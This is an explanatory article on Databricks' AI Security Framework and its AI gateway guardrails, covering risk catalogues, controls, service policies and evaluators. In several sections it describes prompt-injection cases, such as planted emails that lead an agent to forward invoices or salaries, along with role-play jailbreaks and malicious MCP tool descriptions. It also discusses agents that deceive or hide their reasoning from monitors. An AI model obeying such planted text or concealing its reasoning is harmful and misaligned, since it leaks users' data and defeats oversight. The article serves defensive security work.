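# The Databricks AI Security Framework and Mosaic AI Gateway guardrails

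## Databricks, its security framework and its AI gateway

Databricks is an American software company that sells a platform on which other companies store and analyse their data and use it to build AI systems. In 2024 it published the Databricks AI Security Framework, or DASF, a free catalogue of the ways an AI system can fail or be attacked, with countermeasures for each. Later that year it began to offer an AI gateway, a service that sits between a company's software and the language models the software calls, and that can check what passes in either direction. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. The gateway provides one of the countermeasures listed in the framework.

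The customers are mostly businesses with large stores of their own data. Databricks says thousands of them use its gateway, including the carmaker Rivian, the work-planning firm Asana and the car-shopping site Edmunds, and that it handles more than a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a year. Lately the company has been seeking customers who want software that acts on its own. At its San Francisco conference in June 2026, chief executive Ali Ghodsi said that AI is already "plenty smart" and that the hard part is getting it into companies' daily work (Albertson, 2026, *The AGI moment?*). Albertson lists the obstacles Ghodsi has in mind as context, cost and control. Databricks sells the gateway as an answer to the last two.

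### Why a data company wrote a security framework

According to Khawaja, Pamulapati and Albano in *Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF) Version 1.1*, the framework grew out of concern about employees putting sensitive company data into prompts to outside language models, where it might leak. Several organisations had responded by banning ChatGPT. *Managing AI Security Risks*, a December 2023 post by the same three writers for security chiefs, lists some of customers' other concerns: data loss, tampering with training data, model theft and trouble with regulators.

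They acknowledged that the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's security, is in an awkward position, looking obstructive for refusing an AI project or careless for approving a risky one. They also argued that most CISOs had no simple mental picture of what an AI system consists of, so their usual instinct for risk failed them. In Security Magazine's *AI security for CISOs* (2024), Khawaja compared their situation to being told to "secure the building" without being told how many floors it has or what its doors are like. He had watched CISOs debate at length whether securing AI differs from securing ordinary software. In his view, official guidance, such as that of the US standards agency NIST, sorted the risks well at the highest level but often gave technical leaders too little to act on.

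Data scientists had the opposite gap. When their work was mostly research for executives, they rarely needed to talk to the security team. Once their models went into products, the two groups had to work together but lacked a shared vocabulary. In a flyer for a half-day workshop on AI risk, Databricks (2025) called the disconnect between enthusiasts and risk officers a significant factor slowing AI adoption. The framework therefore starts with a diagram of a generic AI system, from raw data to the model's answers, and assigns every risk to one of its parts.

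Slow adoption also hurts Databricks' business, since the company sells tools for adopting AI. "We mostly did this work for our customers," Khawaja and colleagues write in version 1.1 of the framework, and Databricks (2025) kept the sentence in version 2.0. The December 2023 post already assured CISOs that Databricks has controls for all the risks it outlines. Databricks also promotes the framework to a wider audience. Its download page offers the framework to readers "no matter which platform" they use, and *Security framework for AI agents* describes it as "vendor-agnostic". That seems about half right. The risks apply to anybody's AI system, but the instructions for each control lead mostly to Databricks' own manuals, so a team on another platform would have to adapt some of them.

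### The basic terms

Unity Catalog is Databricks' register of data, models, functions and tools, and it holds the permissions on them. If an administrator lets only the finance team read a salary table, a salesperson's query on that table fails. According to Databricks' *AI governance with Unity Gateway*, administrators can now grant and revoke access to AI models and tools with the same privileges they use for tables.

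The gateway manages calls to AI models. For example, if a company's programmers use a coding assistant that runs on an outside model, the company can route the assistant's calls through the gateway to choose which models the assistant reaches, cap spending, and record each request and reply.

A guardrail is an automatic check on what goes into or comes out of a model or tool. For instance, when a customer types a credit card number into a support chatbot, a guardrail can block the message or mask the digits before the model receives them.

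Guardrails exist partly because people can write prompts that get a model to break its rules. Such a prompt is called a jailbreak. For example, a user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, then have the character explain how to build a bomb. In prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in text that the model reads, to make it act against the wishes of its operator or user. For example, an assistant that summarises incoming mail might read a message containing an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, the injection has worked, although the user asked only for a summary. The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection is not sharp, because the latest part of the framework (Databricks, 2026) also counts malicious text that a user types in directly as injection.

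To forward invoices, a system must be able to act as well as write. Such a system is called an agent. In *Agentic AI Security*, Veuve, Khawaja and colleagues describe how one works. The model breaks a request into smaller tasks, picks a tool such as a database query, runs it, evaluates the output and picks the next tool, repeating this until the task is done. People or fixed program code used to make those choices.

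In an example from Databricks, a company's internal agent has one tool for sales figures and another for restricted personnel data, because it serves many kinds of staff. An employee with ordinary access asks it to summarise third-quarter revenue and explain how executive pay affects the operating margin. The agent uses both tools to answer and reveals pay data that the employee has no right to see, even though no one has hacked it. One of the remedies Databricks proposes is to limit the agent to data the person asking may see, so that the personnel tool returns nothing. On Databricks, Unity Catalog enforces these permissions without filtering wording.

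The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Databricks likens it to USB-C. A developer builds a connector to Google Drive once, and any agent that follows the standard can use it. Databricks points out that MCP does not by itself supply permission boundaries or an audit trail. Companies that adopt it largely have to build these controls themselves or buy them from a firm such as Databricks.

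### Versions of the framework

Databricks had outlined the framework before publishing it. A post about the workshop for CISOs, dated 14 December 2023 on Databricks' author page *Omar Khawaja*, already mentions 55 risks, the same number as in the first edition. Databricks announced version 1.0 on 21 March 2024. According to Khawaja in Security Magazine, his team had drawn on more than 100 CISOs from a travelling series of workshops and 15 AI experts from the industry.

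Version 1.1 followed in September 2024. Its authors were Omar Khawaja, a vice president and the company's field CISO; Arun Pamulapati, a senior field engineer for security; and Kelly Albano, who managed product marketing. "Field" in a software company's job titles generally means work with customers, so two of the three worked with the platform's buyers and the third marketed it. This fits what they wrote about their intended readers.

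Databricks announced version 2.0 of the framework on 12 February 2025. For this edition, the company formed a working group with industry experts, mapped the risks and controls to ten outside standards and frameworks, and added business leaders to the intended audience. It also extended the framework to what it calls compound AI systems, in which a model is one of several components.

The newest part, from March 2026, covers agents and brought the catalogue to 97 risks. David Veuve, Nishith Sinha and Caelin Kaplan signed the announcement with Khawaja and Pamulapati. They write that customers were already running agents that query databases, execute code and coordinate with other agents, and that the teams in charge were asking what happens when AI can do things as well as say them. They credit reviewers and contributors at Atlassian, Experian and ComplyLeft, among others.

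The agent extension is labelled "Version 1.0" on its cover because it is the extension's first edition, but the spreadsheet that accompanies the framework lists the same material under DASF v3.0. The extension adds a thirteenth component to the twelve in version 2.0 and refers readers to the earlier whitepaper for those twelve, so anyone who wants the whole framework needs both documents or the spreadsheet.

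### The gateway and its changing name

On 9 September 2024 Databricks released Mosaic AI Gateway in Public Preview, which lets customers use a feature before its general release. Mosaic AI was then the company's brand for its AI tools. The gateway has also been called Agent Bricks AI Gateway, a name that still appears in a product tour Databricks recommends alongside its short summary of the framework.

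In April 2026, on the 15th according to Claw Times (2026), Databricks made the gateway part of Unity Catalog and renamed it Unity AI Gateway. The company has since dropped the "AI" and has evidently edited older posts to match. Its own announcement, Nasi's *Expanding agent governance with Unity Gateway*, now uses the shorter name in both title and text. Databricks' documentation from that spring, *Unity AI Gateway*, uses the longer name. It also shows that the new gateway was still in Beta, an early test stage, and that the previous version was running alongside it.

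Databricks then added new guardrails, service policies for MCP, spending controls, and logs of what passes between agents and MCP tools. Particle.news' *Databricks Expands Unity AI Gateway With Guardrails* (2026) gives the date as 19 May. The new guardrails use a language model to judge each text by a rule that the customer can write. Nasi and Albano, in *What's new in Unity AI Gateway*, present them as a replacement for "rigid, pre-built filters". The service policies determine which tools an agent may call and on whose behalf. Any customer could try the new guardrails in Beta, but service policies were open only to customers who asked their account team for access.

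The full release, or general availability, came later in 2026. Databricks employee Tushar_Parekar reported it on the company's forum in *Announcement*, using the name Unity AI Gateway. It is hard to establish exactly when the name became Unity Gateway because of the editing. Databricks uses the shorter name in its post about the June conference, but Albertson's report from the same event, dated 16 June, is still tagged "Unity AI Gateway".

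Databricks now documents the Mosaic-era guardrails in *Governance for model serving endpoints (legacy)*, which opens by recommending that readers try the newer gateway. A serving endpoint is the address at which a program reaches a model on the platform. The page still labels the old guardrails Public Preview, so they seem to have gone from preview to legacy without a general release.

Service policies have replaced them. According to the current documentation, service policies now implement every guardrail on both models and MCP tools, whereas in May 2026 models had guardrails and MCP tools had policies. A policy determines how a request or response proceeds, based on its content and who is making the call. Customers can use policies supplied by Databricks, write their own, or have the gateway enforce another company's guardrail decisions. On 18 November 2026, Databricks extended service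 policies in Beta to embedding inputs, the texts that a model converts into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning, according to its *Unity Gateway release notes*.

### Where the framework and the gateway meet

Countermeasure 54 in the framework is "Implement AI guardrails", and the gateway is the product that supplies it. Veuve and colleagues title their summary of this control "AI Gateway and Guardrails (DASF 54)", and the documentation link in the agent extension leads to the gateway's manual.

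DASF 54 existed before it was paired with the gateway. In version 1.1 of the framework, which came out in the same month as the gateway's preview, the control reads "Implement LLM guardrails" (LLM stands for large language model). It refers customers to a filter in Model Serving, the Databricks service that runs models. Customers who wanted to screen out personal data had to write their own function. By March 2026 the gateway did both jobs. Some of the same people have worked on both the framework and the gateway. Khawaja was a named author of a November 2024 post on how AI gateways protect agents, and Albano, a marketing manager who co-wrote the framework, also co-wrote the May 2026 announcement of the new guardrails.

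The customer must set up the guardrails in DASF 54, because Databricks, which sorts its controls by the effort they require of the customer, lists this one under "Implementation" rather than "Out-of-the-box". The framework's description is not a fully reliable guide to doing so. The March 2026 text of DASF 54 repeats, nearly word for word, the manual's description of the Mosaic guardrails, and Databricks began to replace those guardrails within about two months. To implement the control on the current gateway, a customer would write or choose a service policy, a term that does not appear in the DASF 54 entry.

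## How the framework matches risks to controls

DASF 54, the guardrail control, is one of 73 controls in the current catalogue. A customer finds it by starting with a part of its AI system, picking the risks that apply there, and looking up the controls Databricks lists for each risk. This process is more useful for some risks than others because some controls fit their risks better.

### Components and risks

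Khawaja and colleagues built version 1.1 of the framework around 12 components of an AI system, grouped into four stages. Databricks kept the stages in version 2.0 and added at least one risk to each.

| Stage | Components | Risks in 1.1 | Risks in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data operations | Raw data, data preparation, datasets, catalog and governance | 19 | 20 |
| Model operations | Algorithms, evaluation, models, model management | 14 | 15 |
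| Deployment and serving | Requests to the model, responses from it | 15 | 19 |
| Operations and platform | Machine learning operations, platform security | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 55 | 62 |

The data stage includes data poisoning (3.1), in which an attacker contaminates the data a model learns from. Label flipping (3.3) is a variant in which the attacker changes only the labels, for example by marking fraudulent payments as legitimate. The model stage includes backdoored models (7.1), which an outsider has trained to misjudge particular inputs. It also includes model theft (8.2), in which an attacker sends a model ordinary queries and builds a copy from the answers.

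The serving stage includes prompt injection (9.1); hallucination (9.8), the tendency of language models to state falsehoods; and accidental exposure (9.10), where a model draws on documents the company has shared too widely. The last stage covers the underlying software, with risks such as poor patching (12.1) and the platform vendor's staff abusing their access (12.4).

Khawaja and colleagues based the list of risks on the kinds of models their customers ran, customers' questions and questionnaires, security reviews of customers' systems, workshops with CISOs, and surveys. They also read published frameworks. The customer input gives the list a practical focus, but they do not report how many customers they asked or how often each risk came up, so readers cannot tell which concerns were common.

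The Databricks AI Security Framework left out some attacks as "nascent", and version 2.0 also excludes them. They include evasion attacks, where someone alters an input until the model misclassifies it, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. "Nascent" is an odd word for evasion, which researchers had studied for about a decade by 2024, and the omission matters to any company whose model screens for fraud or spam. The boundary is also unclear. The entry for risk 9.1 describes malicious prompts as a form of model evasion. The entry for denial of service (9.7) covers inputs designed to waste computing power, but the excluded "energy-latency attacks" do much the same.

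### From a use case to a list of controls

The procedure has four steps. Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions from its product manuals. The company first writes down the use case and its stakeholders.

It then identifies the deployment type. The framework has six, including predictive models trained on a company's tables, external models such as OpenAI's, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The chatbot uses RAG. The deployment type also helps determine who is responsible for each component: the customer, Databricks or another supplier. A company that uses an external model does not control how the supplier trained it.

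In the third step, the company selects the risks that matter for its deployment type, and in the fourth it chooses controls according to how much risk it will accept. Databricks gives each control one of three effort tags. "Out-of-the-box" means the platform does it by default, "Configuration" means the customer changes a setting, and "Implementation" means the customer has to design or build something. Of the 59 controls in version 1.1, 15 are out-of-the-box, 9 need configuration and 35 need implementation, so most require work from the customer.

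The tags are only a rough guide to effort. Control of third-party code libraries (DASF 53) is tagged as out-of-the-box, but an administrator still has to decide which libraries to allow. To check settings afterwards, Khawaja and colleagues recommend Databricks' Security Analysis Tool, which continually compares a customer's configuration with the company's recommended practice.

### The controls for prompt injection

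Risk 9.1 has 13 numbered controls in version 1.1. The first four restrict entry to the platform:

- single sign-on with multi-factor login (DASF 1)
- user groups copied from the company's directory (DASF 2)
- a list of permitted network addresses (DASF 3)
- a private network connection (DASF 4)

Next, the company sets permissions on data (DASF 5) and models (DASF 24), and securely stores the numerical form of documents that RAG searches (DASF 46). It then encrypts its models (DASF 30), secures the endpoints that serve them (DASF 31), and manages outside model suppliers centrally, with limits on the number of queries (DASF 32). Finally, it records prompts and responses in inference tables (DASF 37), applies guardrails (DASF 54), and restricts the outbound connections a model can make (DASF 56).

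Of the 13 controls, three work out of the box, five need configuration and five need implementation. Databricks runs on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but in September 2024 five of the 13, including guardrails and inference tables, were not available on Google's. Outbound restrictions were still in private preview.

Few of these controls would stop a malicious prompt. Login and network limits keep strangers out of an internal tool, but a public chatbot is open to anyone, and an attacker who plants instructions in an email doesn't need to log in. Encrypting the model doesn't help, because the attacker only needs it to process some text. Guardrails are the only one of the 13 numbered controls that inspects the wording of a prompt before the model acts on it. Permissions and outbound restrictions instead limit what the model can reach or send if it follows a malicious prompt.

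Khawaja and colleagues also give some unnumbered advice, such as writing robust system prompts and rejecting queries that do not fit the expected form. They point to products from Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer. They list both companies in the paper's acknowledgements but disclaim any endorsement of outside products.

The list is not very specific to prompt injection. Apart from DASF 56, its controls are the same 12 listed for model inversion (9.2), in which an attacker reconstructs private training data or other hidden details of a model. Without guardrails as well, the remaining 11 are the controls for denial of service. The framework seems to assign controls by component more than by attack.

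The framework doesn't list DASF 10, which keeps old versions of data, as a control for data poisoning or label flipping, even though the description of DASF 10 says customers can use it to undo poisoning. For label flipping, version 1.1 offers encryption and access control, neither of which would stop an employee who already has permission to edit the labels.

The order of the controls in each list is also not a reliable guide to their priority. Khawaja and colleagues describe each list as a ranking that starts at the perimeter and ends at the data. Version 2.0 repeats this description but lists the controls in numerical order. For the risk of badly stored data (1.4), version 1.1 put encryption first and access control last. Version 2.0 puts access control first, apparently because it is control 5 and encryption is control 8.

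### The compendium

The framework's companion spreadsheet, called the compendium, is easier to work with than the long whitepapers. A team can use it to sort risks by component, record which controls are in place, and see which are missing.

The DASF's mappings include two catalogues of attackers' techniques from MITRE, an American non-profit. ATLAS covers attacks on AI, and ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems generally. The mappings also include the top-ten lists of vulnerabilities from the software security group OWASP, and standards from NIST, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and HITRUST, which certifies companies' security. A company that already reports to its auditors under an ISO standard can look up which DASF controls relate to that standard.

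That saves some cross-referencing, but Databricks warns in the compendium's introduction that putting a control in place "does not guarantee compliance" with any set of rules, and that the material may contain errors. The introduction still gives the number of components as 12.

### What the later versions added

The seven new risks in version 2.0 are compromised third-party datasets (1.11), lack of interpretability and explainability (6.3), access to a model through its programming interface (9.11), jailbreaks (9.12), excessive agency (9.13), sensitive data in a model's output (10.6) and initial access to the platform (12.7). Version 1.1 mentioned jailbreaks only in its advice on other risks.

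Version 2.0 also describes each risk's initial effects on the AI system and its effects on the business. Databricks modelled these two categories on the primary and secondary losses in FAIR, a method that expresses risk in money by estimating how often a loss will occur and how large it will be. New worksheets help a team choose controls by use case, impact and legal requirements.

The agent extension's 35 risks fall into three groups. The first 15 (13.1–13.15) concern the agent's core, meaning its planning, memory, and interactions with people and other agents. In memory poisoning (13.1), for example, an attacker plants false information that the agent will later rely on. The other two groups have ten risks each and cover the server and client sides of an MCP connection. On the server side, which offers the tools, an attacker can pass off a malicious tool as a legitimate one (13.18). Risks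 on the client side, which belongs to the agent, include connecting to a malicious server (13.26) and using an interface that hides what a tool is about to do (13.28).

| | Components | Risks | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1 | 12 | 55 | 59 |
| Version 2.0 | 12 | 62 | 67 |
| With the agent extension | 13 | 97 | 73 |

Databricks announced five new controls in version 2.0, but the total number of controls rose from 59 to 67, an increase of eight. The figure of 67 comes from the agent extension, so either the earlier announcement was wrong or Databricks added three more later.

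The agent extension adds six controls, numbered DASF 68 to DASF 73, although Databricks also gives the number as seven in one place. Three of them cover MCP servers, one each for servers run by Databricks, the customer or a third party. The other three cover registering agents and logging what they do, storing an agent's state securely, and registering prompts. Veuve and colleagues describe the six as including least privilege, sandboxing and human oversight, but the control numbers they give for those measures are all below 68. The best-known protections for agents were therefore already in the catalogue, and the extension mostly applied them to new risks.

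### The executive-pay example

The extension's main example is the leak of executive pay. Databricks breaks it into four steps:

1. The company gives its agent both the sales tool and the restricted personnel tool. Each permission looks reasonable alone, but together they exceed what any one user should have.
2. The agent works out that the employee's question needs both tools and queries them in turn, without stopping for a person's approval.
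3. The wording of the question drives the choice of tools. The agent can assess whether it is able to answer, but has no means of assessing whether this employee may see the answer.
4. The agent puts the pay data into a neat summary, with no sign that anything has gone wrong.

In its example, Databricks blames three conditions acting together: excessive permissions, the lack of a human checkpoint, and unvalidated input. But just before the example, it defines a "lethal trifecta" of three different conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted input, and the power to act, for instance by sending email or changing code. Veuve and colleagues connect this idea with the programmer Simon Willison, who coined the phrase, and with Meta's similar "Agents Rule of Two".

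The difference matters because the agent in the example only reads data, without changing records or sending anything outside the company. It is also unclear whether an employee's question counts as untrusted input, since the whitepaper's definition gives websites, incoming email and outside logs as examples, while Veuve and colleagues include users' prompts. A team that checked this agent against the trifecta would probably find one or two of the three conditions and might approve it, even though it would still leak the pay data.

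According to Databricks, removing any one condition mitigates the risk. But the remedies are not equally strong. Limiting the agent to the asker's own permissions (DASF 64) prevents it from revealing data the asker couldn't already access. Human approval (DASF 66) works only if the reviewer notices the problem, and risk 13.10 concerns attackers who wear reviewers down with requests. Databricks claims only that the controls on unvalidated input, which include guardrails and inference tables, limit the damage and make it visible.

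A customer who follows the catalogue could also miss some of these remedies. Databricks presents the example as tool misuse (risk 13.2). The entry for that risk lists 17 controls but omits human approval. It also omits two of the controls that Databricks recommends to address excessive permissions: access rules based on attributes of the user or data (DASF 57), and filters that hide rows or columns of a table (DASF 58).

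### Agents with aims of their own

The agent in the pay example has no bad intentions. AI safety researchers also worry about systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, without any attacker prompting them. The first 15 agent risks concern attacks, errors that spread, and missing records, and mostly leave out this possibility.

Risk 13.7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", comes closest to covering an agent that misbehaves without being attacked. It includes agents that take harmful actions or hide their reasoning from operators and users. But Databricks defines the harmful actions as "triggered by an input" that exploits the agent's reasoning, which makes the risk look like another attack. The part about hiding reasoning could arguably apply to an agent that nobody has attacked. Risk 13.13 covers "malicious or compromised" agents that escape monitoring, but Databricks doesn't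 explain how an agent might become malicious.

The 21 controls for 13.7 reflect the same view. Several concern who can log in or connect, which would do little about an agent whose own aims are the problem. Model evaluation (DASF 45), limits on the agent's access (DASF 64) and human approval would be more useful. Databricks also recommends tracing the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works (DASF 65). This is useful, but if an agent conceals its reasoning, which 13.7 recognizes as a possibility, the trace may not show the real reason for an action.

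### Weaknesses in the design

Many of the risks describe the absence of a control. In version 1.1, 12 of the 55 have names beginning with "Lack of", such as lack of data versioning (1.5), for which the control is to version data. Entries like this work well as a checklist, since a company can easily find out whether it keeps old versions of its data, but the company learns less from them about what might go wrong. They also make it easier for Databricks to claim controls for every risk, because some risks amount to not having a feature that it sells.

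The total also includes repeats. "Discover ML model ontology", in which an attacker works out the categories a model uses, appears as both risk 9.6 and risk 10.3 with the same description. Model inversion and poor storage also appear twice each. The rise from 55 risks to 97 is therefore a poor measure of how much more the framework covers.

A more serious gap is that version 1.1 does not estimate how likely any risk is or how far any control reduces it. The risk entries in version 2.0 and the agent extension likewise consist of a description and a list of controls. Databricks adopted FAIR's division of losses but gives no frequencies or amounts. The extension does call prompt injection the most critical risk for MCP, though without figures. Khawaja and colleagues also assert that real attackers favour simple tactics, which is a fair argument for dealing with logins and patches first. Beyond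 that, a company that can afford only some of the controls has to set its own priorities. General figures might mislead, because the odds depend heavily on what a system does and who can reach it, but even a rough ranking would help.

Khawaja and colleagues describe the framework's controls as generic enough for companies to use on any data platform. Some are, such as multi-factor login, but others in version 1.1 are clearly specific to Databricks' products. DASF 5 amounts to adopting Unity Catalog, and DASF 27 is advice to customers to train their own language model with MosaicML, a company Databricks had bought, "to own your IP". For the six platform risks (12.1–12.6), the controls are Databricks' own security programmes, such as its commitment to deal with critical vulnerabilities within 14 days.

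Later editions use somewhat more neutral wording. Version 2.0 dropped the company's name from the title of the controls chapter and moved the platform description to an appendix. The compendium's mappings help more, because a company on another platform can go from a DASF risk to the matching OWASP or NIST entry and look for a remedy there. It can also ask its own supplier about the platform risks, starting with how quickly the supplier fixes critical vulnerabilities.

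## How Unity Catalog and the gateway check a request

When an agent on Databricks' platform calls a model or tool, Databricks identifies the caller, looks up the caller's permissions in Unity Catalog and sends the call through the gateway, according to Databricks' *AI governance guide*. Service policies then check the request. If they allow it, the model or tool runs, and policies can check the output before it goes back to the agent. The company can also log the exchange.

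### Permissions

A user needs the EXECUTE privilege in Unity Catalog to call a model, and an administrator needs MANAGE to attach a policy to it. Administrators can grant privileges one at a time or write a rule that covers every object with a given tag. According to Databricks' *Migration Guide*, every user in the account has EXECUTE by default on the models Databricks supplies. A company that wants to reserve an expensive model for its engineers has to change this default.

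Within a table, a row filter hides some rows from some users, and a column mask hides or replaces the values in a column. In a payroll table, for example, a row filter could show each manager only her own team, and a column mask could hide bonuses from everyone outside the personnel department. If an agent queries the table with the user's own permissions, the model never receives the hidden values, so no prompt can make the model reveal them.

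That handles the case of the employee with ordinary access who asked about executive pay. It does much less for people with broad access because, as Databricks' *Service policies for AI securables* points out, an agent acting for a user can reach everything the user can. Suppose the head of personnel has an agent that reads her mail, and an attacker emails her instructions for the agent to look up salaries and send them out. She may read the salary table, so her agent may too. Permissions don't distinguish her instructions from the attacker's, so the company also needs to check what the agent sends and receives.

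### What a service policy decides

Service policies are meant to provide that check. They are still in Beta, and a workspace administrator can turn the preview off. The gateway they run on is generally available, and Databricks' announcements can wrongly suggest that the guardrails are too.

A policy returns one of three decisions. ALLOW lets the request or response continue. DENY blocks it. ASK pauses a tool call until a person approves it, and works only before the tool runs. If a custom function returns ASK for a call to a model, Databricks blocks the call, since a model service has no way to get the user's approval.

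When a chat request is denied, the program receives a successful response with a short message naming the policy, instead of an ordinary error. Databricks does this because coding agents resend the whole conversation with each turn, and an error could make them trigger the same block repeatedly. However, monitoring software that only counts error codes will miss these blocks. Denied tool calls do return an error.

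With ASK, an outside agent receives a web address where the user it works for can approve or decline the call, and the agent has to retry after approval. According to Databricks' *Create and attach a service policy*, an approval lasts an hour, and identical calls in that time go through without another prompt. ASK could stop an agent that has followed a planted instruction, provided the user reads the request properly. The company would need DENY to stop an employee who wants to do something forbidden, because under ASK the employee could approve the call.

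A service can have several policies, each with a rank. Databricks runs them from the lowest rank to the highest on requests and in the reverse order on responses. A DENY at one rank prevents later ranks from running.

Policies with the same rank run in two stages. Databricks first runs all the evaluators that can block in parallel, which takes about as long as the slowest one. If none of them denies the request, it runs everything else one after another: custom functions, pattern matching, outside vendors' checks and policies that ask for approval. The second stage continues even if one of these checks returns DENY. A company might block a message for containing trade secrets and still send it to an outside security vendor, because both policies have the same rank. Giving the vendor's policy a higher rank on input prevents the blocked message from being sent.

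Any failure during a check, such as a timeout, a missing field or a bug in a custom function, counts as a DENY. This is more secure, but an outage at the evaluator can make a chatbot unavailable even when its own model is working. Administrators can avoid some surprises by starting a policy in Log mode, which records what the policy would have done without blocking anything.

### The Project Aurora example

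Databricks' *Tutorial* shows how the ranks work on a company's internal chat model. The company wants to block harmful content, questions about a confidential project called Aurora, and answers that contain insecure links. To block these, it attaches one built-in guardrail and two short SQL functions.

| Rank | Policy | On the request | On the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe content, judged by an evaluator | Runs first | Runs last |
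| 10 | Confidential codename, SQL function | Runs second; denies "project aurora" | Runs second; always allows |
| 20 | Insecure links, SQL function | Runs last; always allows | Runs first; denies "http://" or "javascript:" |

If an employee types "Tell me about Project Aurora", the evaluator at rank 1 finds nothing harmful. The function at rank 10 converts the message to lower case, finds the phrase and returns DENY with the reason that requests about confidential projects are not permitted. The policy at rank 20 and the model therefore do not run.

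A prompt that leads the model to produce an http:// link passes all three checks on the way in. On the way out, the check with rank 20 runs first and blocks the answer, so Databricks doesn't need to run the other two.

The example is good for learning the order of the checks but wouldn't protect a real secret very well. "What is the Aurora budget?" doesn't contain the phrase "project aurora", so it passes. The codename function also ignores responses, so the model could mention the project if it has seen documents about it. The link rule is too broad in places. It would also block answers that programmers often need, such as those containing the "http://" address of a test server on their own machine.

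For the codename, Databricks' *Custom guardrail examples* suggests adding an evaluator that reads the recent conversation and flags attempts to get details of a confidential project, even if nobody names it. This should catch more of the questions an employee might ask, but the results would be less predictable.

### Evaluators

Three of the four built-in guardrails use an evaluator: unsafe content, jailbreaks (including prompt injection) and hallucination. Databricks writes the prompt for each, which customers can read but can't change. They can, however, choose a different model as the judge. Databricks has given GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, as an example of a default.

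The evaluator receives the prompt and the text to judge. For a message to a chat model, the text normally includes the last ten messages, so the evaluator can detect a user who works towards a forbidden request in small steps. For a tool call, it receives only the call and its arguments, or the result. It returns a flag for whether the text breaks the rule, usually with a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason if it flagged the text. A positive flag triggers the block regardless of the confidence.

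An evaluator can give different verdicts on the same text. Databricks warns that the variation grows when a customer switches evaluator models or when requests go to different versions of one model. The evaluator also reads whatever an attacker writes, including any instructions addressed to it. For custom evaluators, Databricks puts markers around the text and tells the model to treat it as untrusted data. This probably helps, but it relies on a language model following the right instructions, which is what fails in prompt injection.

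An administrator can put the jailbreak check on a model, where it runs only on input, or on a tool, where it can run before the call, after it, or both. For tools, the settings form selects "after" by default. That suits a tool that fetches email, because the check can find a malicious message before the agent reads it. For a tool that sends email, the administrator has to select the input check as well, because the message has already gone by the time the later check runs.

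The jailbreak check doesn't cover the descriptions that an MCP server supplies for its tools. Agents read these descriptions to decide which tool to use, so a malicious server could hide instructions in them. Companies still need to be careful about which servers they connect to.

Customers can also use OpenJev, which Databricks calls a classification model, as the evaluator. It only flags or allows the text, without giving a reason. It is presumably related to Jev, which the start-up TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes Jev as a "decision model" that reads text but returns numbers, such as the probability that a statement is true. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, slightly less than GPT-5 nano, and its output is free. If OpenJev is similarly cheap, it would suit a check that runs on every message, but employees would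 get less help understanding why the gateway blocked a message.

TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't hallucinate". Jev doesn't write paragraphs, so it can't invent a paragraph of false information, but it can still give a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, which is the error that matters for a guardrail.

### Sensitive Data Detection

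Sensitive Data Detection, the fourth built-in guardrail, matches text against known patterns and doesn't use a language model. In some cases it also does a calculation to check whether a number could be genuine. Databricks' *Detect sensitive data with a service policy* lists 15 categories. Seven are general: email addresses, IP addresses, MAC addresses, vehicle identification numbers, credit card numbers, international bank account numbers and phone numbers. Four are specific to the United States, including Social Security and passport numbers, two to Britain and two to India.

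Credit card numbers, for example, have to pass the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. The check rejects about nine in ten random numbers of the right length.

An administrator can set the guardrail to Deny, which blocks the message, or Mask, which replaces the matched text with a label such as [US_SSN]. A nine-digit number might be a social security number or an order number, so Deny blocks the message only if a word such as "SSN" appears nearby. Mask replaces the number based on its format alone. Databricks reasons that an unnecessary mask does little harm, whereas an unnecessary block stops somebody's work. As a result, Deny lets through some numbers that Mask would hide, although it sounds safer.

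The guardrail doesn't detect names, places or organisations. "Maria Lopez in our Leeds office has been diagnosed with epilepsy" would pass through unchanged, though it is more sensitive than most phone numbers. Databricks recommends adding a custom evaluator for such text and running it after the masking, so that it doesn't receive unmasked card numbers. Ranks reverse on output, so the evaluator needs a higher rank than the masking on input and a lower one on output. So a company that wants this order both ways seems to need separate policies for input and output.

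### Custom and third-party policies

Besides searching for words, custom SQL functions can check which tool an agent requests, with what arguments, and whether it is acting for somebody else. One of Databricks' example policies lets people upload code to GitHub themselves but stops agents from doing it for them. Another requires approval before anyone deletes a code repository. These rules don't depend on a model's judgement, so they give the same answer every time, and they seem to me the most dependable use of service policies for agents. Customers can write policies in Python when they need more complex patterns or want to call another service.

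Some of the information a function reads is untrustworthy. In one example, the function requires each request to carry a tag naming a project that has a budget. The caller writes the tag, so an employee could charge work to someone else's project by typing its number. Databricks therefore tells customers to check separately whether the caller has the right to spend the project's money.

A policy on a tool checks one call or one result at a time, and Databricks doesn't keep a memory of a conversation between requests. A policy therefore can't block an agent's other tools for the rest of a session once the agent has read sensitive data, although that would be a natural way to deal with the "lethal trifecta". For example, the company can require approval for every outgoing email, but it can't use a service policy to require approval only after the agent has opened the salary table.

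Databricks names CrowdStrike and Cyera among its partners for third-party guardrails. Its announcement says CrowdStrike's product can transform requests and responses as well as block them, but the manual says external policies cannot redact. A customer who wants a vendor to remove sensitive text rather than block the whole message should ask how that would work. If the vendor's service is slow or unavailable, the gateway denies the call.

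### Finding out what happened

Once an administrator sets up a trace table, Databricks uses it to record every policy that ran and what it did. This table is a better place to look for blocked requests than a model's inference table, which may have no record of a prompt that a policy stopped before it reached the model.

To see an evaluator's confidence and the exact text it judged, the company must have turned on an inference table for that evaluator before the incident. That table contains copies of the messages the guardrails were supposed to keep private, and the evaluator's reasons may quote them, so the table needs at least as much protection as the original data.

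### The older guardrails

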